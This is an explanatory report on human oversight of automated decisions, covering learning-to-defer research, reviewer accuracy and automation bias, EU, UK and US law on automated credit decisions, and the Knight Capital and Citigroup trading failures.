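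Random samples find errors that all these rules miss. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the American food-assistance programme, using an AI that cannot detect some kinds of error. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary reviews raised that number to 25. When it flagged all the errors it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27.

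If 1% of the 3,680 unreviewed decisions are wrong, the lender makes about 37 undetected errors a day. A sample of 40 of these files a day would contain about eight errors in a month of 20 working days. Reviewers with the skill assumed above would correct five of them but wrongly change 32 correct decisions. The lender should therefore use the sample to measure errors, and have a second person confirm any change. The sample also takes up reviewers' time, and *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) counts such audits as part of the human workload, along with the cases the system refers.

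The EDPS warns that reviewers see sampled decisions only after those decisions have taken effect, and that the review does not protect people outside the sample. It recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low, including different groups of people in the sample, and using the findings to correct the system.

### Learning to defer

Most of these rules are based on how likely the software is to be wrong, but not on whether a person would do better. The same is true of the classical reject option, which dates from C. K. Chow's work in 1957. The system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also estimates how likely the person is to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the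 rule that the system defers if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

Suppose the software has 70% confidence in its prediction for an applicant with many interacting debts, and an underwriter would be right about 60% of such cases. It has 90% confidence for another applicant, whose employer has just changed its name, but an underwriter who could phone the employer would be right 97% of the time. A reject option with an 80% threshold would refer the first applicant to an underwriter and leave the second to the software. Learning to defer would refer the second applicant instead.

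The method applies the break-even rule to each file. After review, the chance that a decision is right is *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*). This exceeds the software's own chance, 1 − *p*, exactly when *p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*. To train such a system, a lender needs past cases that include both the correct answer and the reviewer's answer. Standard training raises the score of the correct answer in every case, and raises the score of "defer" only where the reviewer was right. In a new case, the system selects the option with the highest score.

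The basic method does not account for reviewers' limited time, so it would send every case to one reviewer if that person were consistently more accurate than the model and all the other reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to a team with limited capacity and to errors with different costs. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case. The system then assigns cases to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. The researchers tested it on synthetic bank-account applications based on anonymised real ones, with nine simulated analysts whose error rates followed the researchers' formulas. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and beat an earlier learning-to-defer method in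 five of six scenarios. In the sixth, it was not clearly better than assigning cases at random.

A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and adjusts how many cases it defers to them. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead estimates fatigue from the number of cases a person has handled. That would suit lenders better, because they know at once how many files an underwriter has read but may wait a year to learn whether a decision was right.

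The lender may never learn whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes this as a basic limitation of learning to defer, which needs the correct answer to judge people's past decisions. The training can also fail. In one test in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a competing method deferred every case. At the lender, that would give each of the four reviewers 1,000 files a day, or 25 seconds per file. A fixed limit on referrals would prevent this.

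Most simulations of this kind also assume that people judge a deferred case as they would any other. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians treating hypothetical patients with breathing failure. On decisions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw its prediction, and 55% when they instead saw a message that the model had deferred to them. After that message, they also failed to give a needed treatment more often than without AI (42% compared with 31%), perhaps because they took the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.

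*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an experiment with wildlife-conservation data, found that people's accuracy depended on the messages they saw about the system's prediction and its decision to defer. An underwriter might likewise take a referral as a warning about the applicant, or as a sign that the software found nothing serious. A lender should therefore measure *d* and *f* on referred files, using the same message that reviewers will see in practice.

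### Working conditions that experts recommend

Drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), the EDPS says effective oversight requires reviewers to have a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to act on their own judgement, and intentions that suit the role. The EDPS supports its advice mainly with cases in which oversight failed. These cases show that a condition can matter, but not how much a lender would gain by meeting it.

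Reviewers need information, so a lender should give them access to source documents. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as signal detection, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory distinguishes people's ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones from their readiness to object. If a lender merely tells underwriters to be more suspicious, they might correct 75% of errors instead of 60%, but overturn 15% of right decisions instead of 4%. The break-even share of wrong decisions, at which corrections equal new errors, would then rise from 6.25% to nearly 17%. Payslips and bank statements could help underwriters correct more errors without overturning more right decisions.

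The EDPS also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. An underwriter might write "approve, income £3,200", then find that the software refused the application because of an income of £2,300, and so know which figure to check. The two records also let the lender measure how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the score, and whether they were right to do so. Recording a judgement first may not prevent automation bias, however. In the loan experiment with a conversational assistant described earlier, participants first judged every application on their own and still relied on the AI too much.

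At 15 minutes each, the 320 files need 80 hours of work. Four reviewers with seven working hours each have 28 hours, or 5.25 minutes a file. The lender can accept 5.25-minute reviews, review only 112 files, or use 12 reviewers instead of four. The table assumes that 20% of the selected decisions are wrong and gives hypothetical results for hurried and unhurried reviews.

| Reviewers | Files | Minutes per file | Errors corrected (*d*) | Right decisions overturned (*f*) | Net errors removed |
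|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 320 | 5.25 | 60% | 4% | 28 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.25 | 40% | 8% | 5 |
| 4 | 112 | 15 | 80% | 2% | 16 |
| 12 | 320 | 15 | 80% | 2% | 46 |

A quick look at every file does more good than a thorough look at a third of them if reviewers can correct 60% of the errors in five minutes, but less if haste reduces their performance to the level in the second row. The lender can test this by giving some reviewers more time and comparing their results with those of the others.

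Reviewers need more than formal authority to override the software. Poland's employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into categories that determined how much help they received. According to the EDPS, advisers were allowed to override the result, but they had too much work and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An underwriter who needs a manager's signature to disagree with the software, but not to agree with it, is similarly discouraged from overriding it.

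Quotas can have the same effect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment between 2016 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. Performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued more than their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. A lender could set aside time for review, avoid tying reviewers' pay to the number of files they close, and protect reviewers who override the software for a documented reason, even if the loan later defaults.

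For important decisions, the EDPS also recommends the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to assess a case. If the second person sees the first one's conclusion, the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so a lender with time for two assessments should keep the assessments separate.

Reviewers also have to stay interested in the work. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical errors and for borderline cases. They also wanted clear responsibilities, insight into how the AI decides, and contact with other reviewers. The workshops did not test whether meeting these preferences would help reviewers catch more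 errors.

### Measures that researchers have tested

The EDPS cites research in which showing people an automated system's failures during training reduced automation bias. A lender could use its own software's past mistakes, such as entering an annual salary as a monthly one. But *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the benefits of training and of displaying confidence scores as inconsistent.

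Airports keep screeners alert by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images and telling screeners straight away whether they found them. A lender could do the same with copies of old files, changing an income or hiding a missed payment, as long as no real applicant's decision depends on the result. The lender would have to include unaltered files as well, because a reviewer who rejected every test file would otherwise appear perfect.

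*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives reason to doubt that one planted error keeps people alert for long. Participants checking an AI agent's work resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. Participants were also often very confident after missing a defect, so asking reviewers how sure they feel would not reveal the problem.

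Planted files are more clearly useful for measurement. If each of the four reviewers received one altered file a day, the lender would have 80 results after 20 working days, enough to estimate *d* to within about 11 percentage points. It would need several times as many unaltered files for a useful estimate of *f*, because wrongful overrides are rare. The lender should vary how it alters the files, or reviewers will learn to spot the test files instead of the errors.

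### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers change, equals *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *p* is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers overturn, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that they overturn. Good and bad reviewers can therefore have the same override rate. If 5% of 320 decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer overturns those 16 and agrees with the software 95% of the time. A reviewer who overturned 16 files at random would have the same agreement rate but would mostly create new errors. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure is a good reason to investigate, but it is not enough to determine whether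 the officers were thinking for themselves.

Even a high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are improving decisions. If they override 48 of 320 decisions, or 15%, they may have corrected 38 errors and introduced 10, or corrected 10 and introduced 38. Comparing reviewers' override rates is more informative if the lender assigns files to them at random. If one reviewer then overturns 2% of decisions and another 15%, at least one of them is making many mistakes, and rechecking their files can show which.

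Repayment records help a lender judge some overrides. Suppose reviewers turn 500 refusals into loans, and the model predicts that 60 of these borrowers will default. If only 40 do, the reviewers probably had information the model lacked, although a good year for the economy could also explain the lower number. When reviewers turn an approval into a refusal, the lender has no repayment record and has to judge the decision by the documents.

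The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well oversight works. A lender can start by exempting from review a random tenth of the selected files, excluding those of applicants with a right to review. This gives 32 files a day, or 640 in a month. Other employees then check these decisions, and 640 that were reviewed, against the original documents. If review works as assumed, they will find errors in about 20% of the unreviewed decisions and 11% of the reviewed ones, a difference too large to be chance. At 15 minutes a file, the check takes about 46 working days for one employee, and the lender can still correct the errors it finds.

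## What does the law require of human oversight in credit decisions?

Most laws on credit decisions require a lender to make a person available or to give reasons for a refusal. Some also require that person to have the skill and authority to change the decision. None of the main laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States expressly requires a lender to show that its reviewers improve decisions.

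The differences affect people like the applicant described earlier, whom a lender refused because its software misread a monthly income of 3,200 as 2,300. In the EU and the UK, that applicant can usually ask for a person to review the automated refusal. In the US, the applicant receives a short list of reasons, which may not reveal the mistake.

### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent,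 it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Lenders and applicants can disagree about whether automation is "necessary", since a bank could employ more underwriters instead.

The article left a gap where one company produces a score and another decides on the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, addressed such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused OQ a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case noted that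 the lender could not have explained the score either, because it lacked that information.

In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court observed that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. It warned that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies circumvent Article 22, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the applicant never invokes it.

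Having an employee make the final decision therefore does not exempt a score from the rules on automated decisions if the employee nearly always follows it. This brings the law closer to examining a person's effect on the outcome, but "draws strongly" sets no percentage. Suppose a bank's underwriters refuse 97 of every 100 applicants below a certain score. They may be copying the score, or they may have read each file and found that the score was usually right. A court could compare applicants with the same score but different circumstances, such as one who missed payments while in hospital and one who missed them for no apparent reason. If such facts never change the outcome, the score determines it. The CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had played the determining role in OQ's case, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*.

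### Reasons that an applicant can use

A right to contest a decision is of little use to an applicant who doesn't know what caused it. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU ruled that the assessor must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court said it may also be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

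Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* reports that sending the customer the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. SCHUFA could no longer refuse OQ an explanation just by saying that the weights were secret.

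An explanation of this kind could solve the whole problem for the applicant whose income was misread. A lender might write that it used a monthly income of €2,300 and would have approved the loan at €2,900. The applicant would see the mistake and could send a payslip. Explanations help less when the model is at fault, because an applicant can't judge its weights from one file any better than an underwriter can.

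The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, adds similar rights specifically for loans. Sargeant's *Mind the Gap* notes that it requires a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of an automated creditworthiness assessment. The consumer can also ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Sargeant also notes that the EU is considering simplifying Article 22, so the general rule may become weaker while the rule for lenders becomes stronger.

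### Duties on the system and its users

The EU's AI Act regulates systems as well as individual decisions. It classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except for systems that detect fraud. The creditworthiness category does not cover loans to companies, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading algorithms.

Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, in proportion to its risks, autonomy and context of use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that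 builds its own credit model has both sets of duties.

These requirements for a reviewer's ability are the most explicit in any of the laws compared here, but they do not require a person to approve each loan. A lender could plausibly comply by having trained employees watch the system, investigate unusual patterns and suspend it when necessary. Awareness of automation bias offers only modest protection, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment passed on a model's bias despite a warning.

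The provisions on high-risk credit systems do not apply yet. Many guides still give 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* both give 2 December 2027. The EU changed the date in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and procedures. The original Act exempted most systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If the exemption now runs from the new date, a credit model that a bank introduces in 2027 could stay outside the rules for years.

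The European Banking Authority, which develops common banking rules for the EU, compared the AI Act with the detailed rules on lending and risk management that banks must already follow. In November 2025 it reported that they were complementary, with no significant contradictions, although banks would need to do some work to combine them. The Act itself allows for the overlap. For example, a bank meets the duty to monitor a high-risk system if it follows the internal governance rules in financial law. However, those rules exist largely to keep banks solvent, and a process designed to catch bad loans may miss wrongful refusals.

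### Britain's choice between review and safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. A lender may now make a fully automated decision from ordinary financial data without relying on one of the old exceptions. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnic origin. In return, the lender must tell applicants about significant automated decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

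These safeguards apply only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase the Act does not define. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, interprets it in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making), a draft published on 31 March 2026. Under the draft, the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still be changed, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The ICO also expects the reviewer to be trained in the system's logic and limitations and to consider the data behind the decision. The reviewer should meet these criteria every time, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did.

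Designing the system does not count as human involvement in a credit decision, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Spot checks do not count either, because they leave some decisions unchecked. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system profiles customers and decides whether to offer them higher credit limits. No person reviews a case unless the customer objects, so the decision is solely automated.

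The ICO accepts that a machine makes no decision of its own when it applies a simple human rule, such as a list of payment cards that a shop accepts. A lender's model does more than that when it evaluates someone's income and repayment history, even if a manager chose the 9% risk threshold above which it refuses credit.

At the lender that decides 4,000 applications a day and sends 320 to underwriters, the other 3,680 decisions are therefore solely automated. So are any of the 320 that an underwriter approves without really considering them. The test suggested earlier exempts a random tenth of the selected files from review to see whether review works. Those 32 decisions also become solely automated, so the lender must give the applicants the safeguards.

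#### The incentive for token review

Sargeant objects that the undefined phrase gives firms a reason to add token oversight to avoid accountability. The Act creates this incentive because a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the provisions, so the safeguards do not apply. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, describes employers as choosing between involving a person meaningfully and applying the safeguards, and lenders have the same choice.

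Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants a day and 2% of them ask for a human review that takes 15 minutes. These reviews take five hours of staff time a day. Reviewing all 1,000 files for 15 minutes each before the decision would take 250 hours. In five hours, an underwriter could look at each file for only 18 seconds. Because genuine review of every file costs far more than the alternatives, a lender that wants to save money will either automate openly and provide the safeguards, or have someone glance at the files and claim that the safeguards do not apply.

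The underwriter's glance at the file before a refusal could leave the applicant worse off than no review at all. Under the ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a person who reviews a decision on request should have the original facts and consider any new evidence from the applicant. That reviewer would see the payslip showing an income of 3,200, while the underwriter might have seen only the 2,300 on the screen. If the lender treats the underwriter's check as meaningful, it can refuse the later review that would have found the error. The applicant would then have to persuade the ICO or a court that the check was not meaningful.

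The draft guidance rules out token involvement, which answers part of the objection. But the ICO's own *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Sargeant also doubts that human oversight makes decisions less biased, even when it is well meant, and criticises the focus on sensitive data. A model that isn't given an applicant's ethnic origin can still discriminate through other data, such as a postcode.

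The meaning of "meaningful involvement" could still change, because ministers can make regulations that define which arrangements count. In *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will follow, probably not before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Courts will have to take the code into account, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance.

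Sargeant proposes that anyone refused a loan should have a right to reasons, whether a person, a machine or both made the decision. She models this on the American system. A lender would gain nothing by adding a token reviewer, because it would still have to explain the refusal.

### Reasons without a reviewer in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to send an adverse-action notice when they refuse credit, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must state the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A lender cannot merely write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to match the factors the lender actually considered, even if an applicant would not see how a factor relates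 to repayment.

This duty applies equally to decisions made by underwriters and by models. It does not require a human to make the decision or review it afterwards. It can still affect how a lender designs its system, because a lender that cannot identify the real reasons for a model's refusals cannot lawfully use that model to refuse credit. Sargeant also argues that lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate.

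The reasons a lender gives may not help an applicant find an error. Regulation B's sample form includes "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which would be accurate in the case of the misread payslip. The commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Someone who earned $3,200 a month might conclude that the lender had strict standards, without learning that it had used $2,300. An explanation that met the Dun & Bradstreet standard would be more likely to reveal the mistake. Applicants have a better chance of correcting an error in a credit report, because a separate law requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report and gives the applicant the right to dispute the information.

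The notice duty has proved more stable than other parts of Regulation B. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed removing liability for neutral lending policies that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. It proposed no change to the requirement to give reasons. Notices could not easily replace that liability, because applicants see only their own refusal and cannot compare it with others.

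States can enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest's underwriting used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and automatically refused applicants who were not at least permanent residents. Earnest had also allegedly failed to test its models for such effects and sent inaccurate adverse-action notices. The company agreed to improve the governance and testing of its models. Because it settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

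According to the Attorney General, Earnest had also trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. Adding more people who decided the same way would not have fixed this, because the models had learned from such decisions. An underwriter reviewing one refused application could have seen the college's default rate, but not its effect on thousands of Black and Hispanic applicants. Someone had to compare outcomes across groups to find that effect, and needed the power to remove the factor to correct it.

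### Oversight of the model by experts

American bank supervisors describe this kind of oversight in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence in the organisation to get the model changed. This covers presence and ability, and comes close to covering effect, because challenge is not effective if nobody listens to the critic.

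Effective challenge is suited to catching errors that an underwriter cannot see in a single file, such as the earlier example's wrong estimate of how quickly default risk rises with the credit limit. A validator could ask where the estimate came from, test other values and object to using it at limits far above those in the data. The guidance supports such objections by warning that a sound model can be risky if a bank misuses it, and that extending a model beyond its original purpose adds uncertainty.

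How much challenge a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines the model's purpose with its exposure, meaning how important its output is to the bank's business decisions. If a bank measures exposure by portfolio size, for example, a model that sets limits on $5 billion of credit cards would receive closer scrutiny than one for a $20 million loan programme. This is sensible for the bank's safety but can leave applicants unprotected. A small programme that wrongly refuses a few hundred self-employed people may harm them seriously, even if its model is immaterial to the bank.

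The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover nonbank lenders, such as Earnest Operations.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. A bank must therefore use its general risk management to choose suitable controls for them. For example, the guidance covers a traditional scoring model but not a language model that drafts the credit proposal, although both can influence the same approver. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another bank regulator, issued its version of the guidance in the bulletin *Model Risk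 Management* (2026). The bulletin announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, and withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

### Can a regulator tell whether a reviewer could have said no?

A regulator can usually establish whether a lender's reviewers are able to change decisions, but it is much harder to establish whether a reviewer seriously considered a particular past decision. The most useful evidence combines the lender's records with tests, because each leaves some questions unanswered.

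| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions in the lender's software | Whether a reviewer can enter a different decision without a manager's approval | Whether managers discourage overrides |
| Time spent and documents opened | Whether the reviewer looked at the payslip | Whether the reviewer compared it with the income on screen |
| Past overrides | Whether the changes took effect or managers reversed them | Whether reviewers missed other errors |
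| Test files with a planted error | Whether reviewers notice the error and act on it | Whether they are as careful with ordinary files |

In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The second condition is important because a high rate of agreement proves little by itself.

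A regulator could separate careful reviewers from passive ones by drawing 400 reviewed files at random and comparing them with the original documents. Suppose the software's decision was wrong in 20 of them. If the reviewers corrected 12, they could change outcomes and did. If they corrected none, something is wrong with the process, because even reviewers who caught only 15% of errors would miss all 20 less than 4% of the time, assuming that each error was equally easy to spot. The regulator would also need to count the correct decisions that reviewers overturned.

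Such a test shows whether reviewers used their power, but it doesn't fully establish whether they had it. They may fail to correct errors because they lack the payslips, because a manager punishes overrides, or because they have stopped paying attention. The regulator can distinguish these causes by interviewing staff, reading targets and bonus rules, and asking a reviewer to override a test decision while an inspector watches for obstacles, such as a demand for a second signature.

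It is harder for an individual applicant to show that someone read their file, because a good average does not prove it. The UK draft guidance requires meaningful involvement in every decision that a lender treats as human, but the only direct evidence may be a note that says "reviewed and agreed". The note is more convincing if it mentions a fact from the documents that the model did not use. Finding the same words on 300 other files from that day would weaken it.

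Lenders also need to keep evidence long enough to check reviewers' decisions against outcomes. Regulation B generally requires them to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, though banks will have to keep these logs as part of their records under financial law. Six months would be too short to compare a reviewer's approvals with defaults over the following year.

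In the EU and the UK, the GDPR makes a lender responsible for demonstrating that it complies with the regulation's basic principles, which include fairness and transparency. A lender that claims a person made a decision should therefore be able to produce evidence of it. If a regulator finds only a name and a timestamp, it has good grounds to treat the decision as automated. Green similarly proposes that organisations should have to justify their form of oversight, but he would require the evidence before the system makes its first decision.

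## How can people control trading systems that act faster than they do?

People control fast trading systems mainly by setting limits in advance for software to enforce, and by reviewing afterwards what the system did. They can also watch the system and stop it, but a fault can do great damage before anyone understands what is happening.

Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each worth $5,000, for a total of $5 million a second. If a trader needs 30 seconds to notice the fault and stop the algorithm, it will have sent $150 million of orders. If the firm's software blocks every order after the first $20 million, the orders stop after four seconds, however slowly the trader reacts. The important human decision is choosing the $20 million limit, which someone may have done months earlier.

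Limiting how fast orders go out can give the trader time to intervene. If the software lets through only 50 orders a second, the algorithm sends $7.5 million of orders in 30 seconds and takes 80 seconds to reach $20 million.

Thirty seconds is an optimistic estimate of how quickly people can respond. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises Britain's largest banks and investment firms, recorded a much slower response at the London broker of the American bank Citigroup. In May 2021, Citigroup's software began turning one client's order into about 600 orders a second. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's IT staff sought approval from a trading desk and had cancelled the original order by 14:45, after the software had generated 1,066,493 orders. Generating that many at 600 a second takes almost half an hour, so the fault had probably been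 running for more than ten minutes before the exchange noticed.

### A missed server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of securities markets, reconstructed the event in its order settling the case against the firm.

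According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was preparing its order router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work.

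The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders when a parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and did not retest the rest. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the programme started, seven servers processed orders with that setting correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending child orders without counting the shares it had already traded.

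Knight had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it did not own. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of a single order would have let almost all of them through.

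The firm had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unexplained positions collected, but had not linked it to any control that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed this limit within the first second.

Senior employees saw the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or generate alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight's technologists then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

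Knight had people on the loop throughout, but they had neither the information to find the fault nor clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. If they had been told to disconnect it first and investigate later, they could have limited the loss without understanding the fault.

### A mistyped order at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value, and then approved the order. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

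The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader did not notice the error. The trader checked a field that should have shown the basket's total value, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58 million. This was close enough to what the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. Some warnings concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most concerned soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of these with one click. A final confirmation box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

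| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248bn |
| The execution system rejected more | 7 | $7bn |
| Other controls suspended orders that had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| The rest could continue trading | 42 | $24.6bn |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. This was a small fraction of the basket, partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day. A faster algorithm could have sold much more in the same time.

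The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket's value, but they applied to each order separately, with a maximum of $2 billion or 200 million shares. A basket of 349 orders just under $2 billion each could total almost $700 billion without triggering the limit on value. Citigroup later reduced this limit to $250 million, but the same number of orders could still total $87 billion. Capping the total requires a limit on the whole basket. The bank's New York desk had had such a hard block since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have stopped every order.

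London had only a soft block of $100 million on the whole basket. The basket triggered it, but because of the missing data, the warning did not give the basket's value. According to the PRA, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the 711 messages to see the warning.

Other employees were supposed to watch the orders after they left the trader's screen. The staff responsible were on leave, and a desk that normally monitored clients' orders was covering for them. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not escalate them. When the market fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and checked newswires to find the cause. Another team's monitoring software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

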